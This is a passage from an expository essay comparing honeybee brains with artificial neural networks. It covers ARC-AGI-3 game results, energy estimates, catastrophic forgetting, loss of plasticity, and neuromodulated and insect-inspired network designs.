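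The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with animals, because a bee keeps its own memory between actions. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same interface. ARC Prize reports results for both and argues that a system with general intelligence should eventually manage with the standard one.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. The model kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do over the next several moves, in a shorthand it had devised for the game. Researchers can only infer the bumblebees' plans from how the bees move, so these notes are better evidence of a plan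 than anything available for the bees.

It is harder to say how unfamiliar the problems were. The games in the main test are not public, but sample games are, so developers can train models on similar ones. Frieder's team trained on recordings of its own agents, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to reward. No weights changed in response to the test games, but the kind of task was no longer new. The bumblebees had a comparable advantage, since they had already earned sugar by pushing the ball.

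The games are also much simpler than the real world, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every game has a definite goal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the advance looks real, but says it is unknown how robustly the model can build such descriptions of a game, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks.

Tests on real work support that caution. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the group's criteria. GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met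 the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a player sees at once whether a move in a game worked, while a poor research plan can look finished. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants. In the games, the player must also work out the goal, but that goal does not depend on anyone's unstated wishes.

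Epoch found that deep networks fell short of skilled people, which does not show that a bee would do better. The successful bumblebees also seem to have reused what they already knew, and none opened the two-step puzzle box without help. The bumblebee's remaining advantage is that it solved a physical problem with its body, moving a real ball that could roll the wrong way, and a computer game does not test this.

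### Energy, data and size

Nobody has published how much energy GPT-6 Astra used on these games, but ARC Prize reports that the adapted run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time, so ARC Prize also estimated the energy their brains used. At 20 watts, a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, which would cost 0.6 cents as electricity.

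Scaling down the same 20 watts gives a rough estimate of the power a honeybee's brain uses. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and a bee's about one milligram, so scaling by weight gives 14 microwatts (millionths of a watt). Scaling by number of neurons, from 86 billion to 810,000, gives about 190 microwatts. Bee neurons differ from human neurons, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Neither estimate includes flight, which uses far more energy than the bee's brain does.

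Energy use is easier to interpret than price, and it can be estimated for Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system. The system scored 75.56 in a nine-hour run on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, without an internet connection. The card can draw up to 600 watts, so the run used at most about 5.4 kilowatt-hours, plus what the rest of the computer used. At 600 watts, the card draws at least three million times as much power as the estimate for a bee's brain and 30 times as much as a human brain.

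| System | Neurons or connections | Power | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee brain | 810,000 neurons, roughly 150 million to 1 billion synapses | roughly 14 to 190 microwatts (estimate) | All the bee's behaviour |
| Larger Bee-Nav network | 10,820 weights | not reported separately | Pointed a drone home from nearby |
| Network trained from scratch on grid puzzles | 76 million parameters | not reported | 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 |
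| Frieder's system | 176 billion parameters | up to 600 watts for the graphics card | 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 |

Comparing efficiency requires measuring the energy used on the same task, but a bee cannot play ARC-AGI-3 and Frieder's system cannot forage. The power figures therefore do not show that the bee is millions of times more efficient. They also exclude the energy used to train the language model and the evolution that produced the bee.

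Size is less of a barrier than it seems from the largest models. The 76-million-parameter network has fewer parameters than even the lowest estimate of the bee's synapses, but it solved more than a third of a set of puzzles that were hard for much larger models in 2025. Parameters and synapses are not equivalent, so this comparison is rough. Frieder also made the large model smaller by removing some of its parts and storing most of the rest at three bits per number. At three bits each, 176 billion parameters occupy about 66 gigabytes, more than a million times as much as the larger Bee-Nav network.

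### The deficits that remain

Deep networks no longer generally fail at recognizing sameness, and large pretrained models can learn new rules from fewer examples than a honeybee needs. The best of these models also work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. The failures of 2018 are therefore no longer good evidence that deep networks lack these abilities.

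No single artificial system has been shown to match samples, compare numbers, find its way home and switch to new flowers within the bee's limits of a few weeks of experience and less than a thousandth of a watt. Small networks have some of these abilities separately. It is unclear whether combining them is especially difficult or whether few engineers have had a reason to try, since a larger computer is usually available.

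Several other comparisons between bees and networks have never been made on equal terms. To test sameness and number, a researcher could give networks the views a bee gets in a Y-maze, the same 60 or so rewarded choices and the same unrewarded tests, including displays where number and edge length lead to different choices. One network could start from random weights, another from weights trained on natural scenes, and a third could be a general vision-language model. Comparing their results would show how much prior training contributed.

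For the ball problem, an equivalent test would use a small robot that had learned separately that the blue ring is worth reaching and that the ball moves. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20 per cent, so general models are improving at physical tasks too. A robot test should include the same comparison groups as the bee experiment and count the first choice separately from later corrections. Researchers could then ask how much of the bee's and the robot's solutions came from earlier training.

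## Networks that keep learning or change state

A honeybee forager keeps learning for the rest of its life, and how it uses what it knows depends on its hunger and its job. Deep networks at first failed to recognise sameness because of how they were trained, but their difficulties with lifelong learning and shifting priorities could come from their design. Most networks stop changing their weights after training and have no counterpart to octopamine or juvenile hormone. If so, better data would not remove these difficulties, and engineers would have to build networks differently.

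### How new training erases old skills

Two weights are enough to produce catastrophic forgetting. Take a network with the output

y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. In task B, only the first input is 1 and the output should be 0.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
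| After further training on B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on A and B together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on task A raises both weights equally from zero. Task B uses only the first weight, so training on B lowers that weight to zero and halves the network's answer to A. Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, but the network forgets A because nothing in the training on B preserves it.

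Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training (replay) or by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation. Sparse coding, as in the bee's Kenyon cells, also helps.

Current language models still forget old facts as they learn new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 if it had learned each fact from one repeated statement, and 46 per cent if it had learned each from 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and questions with answers.

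In another test, the team varied how the model learned one early fact separately from how it learned ten later ones. Accuracy on the early fact was 44 to 48 per cent when the later facts came as varied examples, and 8 to 9 per cent when they came as repeated statements. How the model had learned the early fact made no clear difference.

After repetitive training, the model failed every question about some facts it had learned, but it still kept a median of 69 per cent of the increase in probability that training had given to the statements of those facts. The later training had evidently made the knowledge unusable without erasing it.

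### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, regardless of how much it remembers. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks using labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to distinguish a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses. Early on, networks trained by ordinary backpropagation classified up to 88 per cent of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

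The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although the floor had not changed. Most of the units in its neural network had become inactive.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. They conclude that gradient descent needs some randomness to keep learning, but in their photograph experiment a standard penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), deep networks made only of linear units do not lose plasticity. The loss therefore depends on the network and training method, and fairly small changes can prevent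 it.

### What deployed models do instead

Developers mostly avoid both problems by not changing a released model's weights. Dohare and colleagues write that when developers have a lot of new data, they most commonly discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Between releases, a model relies on long inputs, document searches and stored notes.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its existing test results and safety reviews, rather than the computing time. *RADE* (2026) recommends changing weights rarely, only for patterns that have proved stable, and then checking that old skills still work.

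Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much stored notes improve the performance of AI agents. The agents attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests four times, and all could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent with a memory wrote a short rule that it could look up later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. With corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 25 to 40 per cent.

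The weights never changed, so this is lasting learning by a fixed network with an external memory. But the agents faced the same 97 requests each time, so an agent with corrections could succeed by looking up an answer it had already received. The experiment does not show how much the notes help with new requests. The researchers also work for a company that makes the memory system.

An agent can also lose information it has stored in notes. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which condensing an agent's memory lost 60 per cent of the facts in it.

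Some specialised networks keep updating their weights. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, describes models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations appeared over five years. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the newest data. For general language models, *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lifelong memory without full retraining as a central open problem.

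### Models that update themselves

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. In their analysis, a standard model's parts work at two extreme speeds. Attention responds to every new fragment of text, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training.

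The Hope model has a chain of memory blocks that update their own weights as it reads, at rates ranging from frequent to rare. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned. The slow blocks retain it, so the model may be able to recover part of what a fast block loses.

The most relevant test used two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that the models had to learn from material in their input. An ordinary model could translate each language when it learned that language alone, but when it learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to what it could do from its original training. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's scores for each language alone.

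In-context learning can therefore suffer from interference too. But the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may be less affected. Hope also did poorly without standard attention when it had to find one of several items hidden in a text of 16,000 fragments. It succeeded 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for an ordinary transformer. A version that combined the memory blocks with attention scored 60.8 per cent, so blocks that update slowly seem to work best as an addition to attention.

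Letting a network modify itself also makes it less stable. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the self-modifying part of Hope to images and has to limit the size of each update to keep the network stable.

### Simulated gas and self-controlled plasticity

Engineers began adding chemical-style signals to networks long before these models. In 1998 Phil Husbands and co-workers at the University of Sussex described GasNets, which they modelled on nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue without using synapses. Each unit has a position on a plane, and some units release a simulated gas when active. The gas changes how strongly nearby units respond:

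output = tanh(k · s)

In simplified form, the unit's output is tanh(k · s), where s is the sum of its weighted inputs, k is a gain that depends on the local gas concentration, and tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. The full version also adds a constant to k · s. With s at 0.5, a gain of 0.25 gives an output of 0.12 and a gain of 4 gives 0.96. The same wiring can therefore behave quite differently when the gas level changes.

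Husbands and colleagues evolved GasNets to steer a robot towards a triangle and away from a rectangle under changing light. Good controllers evolved in far fewer generations with the gas than without it. Networks without the gas could also solve the task, so the gas mainly made a solution easier to find.

A GasNet's gas changes how units respond but leaves the weights alone. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, built networks that control changes in their own connections. Each connection has a fixed part and a part that changes with experience:

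effective weight = w + α · H

H_new = H + M · x · y

H starts at zero and must stay between −1 and 1. x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving units, and M is a signal that the network itself computes. This is a three-factor rule in which M acts as a neuromodulator. Gradient descent sets w and α between "lifetimes", and within a lifetime only H changes.

Suppose w is 0.2, α is 0.5, x is 1 and y is 0.8. If M is 0.5, H rises to 0.4 and the effective weight doubles to 0.4. If M is zero, the event leaves the effective weight at 0.2. If M is −0.5, the effective weight falls to zero.

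In one test, the network had to identify which of four random patterns was the target. In each trial it received two patterns, indicated whether the target was one of them, and then got a reward or a penalty. The patterns changed after about 15 trials. Networks that controlled the modulating signal M learned the task. Networks with fixed weights failed under the same training, and so did networks whose connections changed without a modulating signal.

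The gains in language were much smaller. Miconi and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one. Modulation reduced perplexity from 104.3 to 102.5 in a small model with the total number of trained parameters held constant. A larger model improved from 62.5 to 61.4.

### Insect-inspired networks in 2026

Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, tested a controller for a simulated agent that had to balance reaching food against avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. The controller has separate modules for heading and for sparse memory, loosely based on the central complex and mushroom bodies. Four smaller modules output proposed actions, such as approaching or avoiding, and a learned "arbiter" weights each proposal.

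Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, borrowed from the fruit fly's mushroom body. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and added small modules that continued to learn. A random expansion like the one at the Kenyon cells helped send each input to a suitable module, and each module made predictions at fast, medium and slow learning rates. Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, separated skills further by giving each class of picture its own isolated group of units.

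| Study | Task | Baseline | Insect-inspired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples | Food, obstacles and a predator | Average score of −3,778 for a standard recurrent network | −2,799 (higher is better) |
| Yan and colleagues | 100 simulated odours in overlapping stages | 19.1% average accuracy during learning | 30.1% |
| Yan and colleagues | Four sets of simulated robot-arm tasks | 49.5 to 58.8 points lower for the best method without replay | 79.1 to 94.5% success |
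| Bazhenov and colleagues | Handwritten digits in two stages | 20 to 30% after the second stage | 80 to 90% |

Staples' result is the least certain. It comes from six training runs per design, and scores varied so much between runs that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 15 such comparisons. Even the best design did poorly, since the penalties in the scoring formula imply that its agent spent an average of at least 65 steps per attempt within the predator's range, out of a maximum of 256. The agent also had no hunger or energy level, so its priorities could shift with its surroundings but not with its bodily needs, whereas a bee's shift with both.

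The gains in the robot-arm tasks are much larger, but the comparison leaves out methods that store old examples and replay them. The source of the improvement is clearer in the odour experiment, where most of it came from sending odours to separate modules. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, this raised average accuracy from 19.1 to 27.4 per cent. Giving each module three predictions at the same learning rate raised it to 28.4, and using three different rates raised it to 30.1.

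Bazhenov and colleagues protected old digits by freezing the units responsible for them. In one test they left those units free to change, and accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40 per cent. So separation alone was not enough, and the experimenters had to specify what to protect. In a bee, a neuromodulator might control what is protected, but none of these three designs includes one. Yan and colleagues leave richer neuromodulation to future work.

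### Whether a global signal is a missing ingredient

Some biological evidence supports the view that networks need global signals acting on several timescales. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that pairing an odour with sugar strengthens Kenyon cell responses within 5 to 15 minutes in honeybees and fruit flies, while the denser contacts that come with a long-term memory form more slowly. Reward signals seem to help trigger both changes. A network whose weights are fixed after one training phase has no equivalent to these changes.

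The opposing view is that a fixed network can already act as many different ones. A network can change its priorities with hunger if one of its inputs represents hunger. Let s be 1 when the bee tastes sugar, let f be 0 when it is hungry and 1 when it has fed, and let the unit that extends the tongue compute

output = max(0, s − 2f)

A network that receives hunger as an input can respond to sugar with an output of 1 when the bee is hungry and 0 when it is fed, without any change in its weights. In a larger network, such an input could suppress one group of units and allow another to become active. In a language model, an instruction can have a similar effect through attention. Shifting priorities are therefore weak evidence of an architectural gap between bee brains and artificial networks.

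Lifelong learning is harder to settle this way. Any modulator can be simulated, since GasNets and Backpropamine both run on ordinary computers. A recurrent network with fixed weights can also imitate a learning rule by storing in its activity what the rule would have stored in its connections, but it may need to be much larger. In the pattern test, a plastic network of 200 fully connected units had 40,000 changeable values of H, while the fixed-weight network could store information only in the activity of its 200 units. A transformer is less restricted because it can consult its whole input, but the length of that input is limited.

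Memory size does not fully explain the pattern test results either, because the plastic networks without modulation also had 40,000 values and failed. Something about the modulating signal helped training find a solution, as the gas had helped evolution. The fixed-weight network did not learn the task with this training, but some other setting of its weights might have worked.

The evidence so far therefore better supports the claim that modulation helps deep networks learn than the claim that they need it. Researchers have also mostly tested the parts of the proposal separately. Hope works on several timescales but has no global signal resembling a chemical one, while Backpropamine has such a signal but resets its changeable connections after each short lifetime.

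### Separating what a network can express from what it learns

A better experiment would use a simulated forager with a long life. Its flowers would change value, some old flowers would become rewarding again after a long gap, and its energy would rise and fall. Researchers could compare four networks:

- one with fixed weights and the energy level as an input;
- one whose connections change with local activity alone;
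- one that also has a single global signal controlling those changes;
- one with both a fast and a slow global signal.

All four would need the same training, a similar number of trained parameters and, as far as possible, equal capacity for new memories. Another control would replace the global signals with random ones of the same average strength, to test whether any extra variation helps. The lives would need to be long, because Dohare and colleagues' networks learned well in early tasks and lost the ability only later.

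If the network with two signals wins, the researchers would then retrain the fixed-weight network to copy the winner's choices step by step. If the copy forages just as well with new flowers, the fixed network could express the behaviour all along, and modulation only made it easier to learn. If the copy fails, they would enlarge it and train it again. Success at a moderately larger size would mean that modulation is a matter of efficiency. If the size needed kept growing with the length of the forager's life, a fixed network of practical size could not replace changeable connections. Comparing the second network with the fourth would then show how much of their advantage depends on the global signals.
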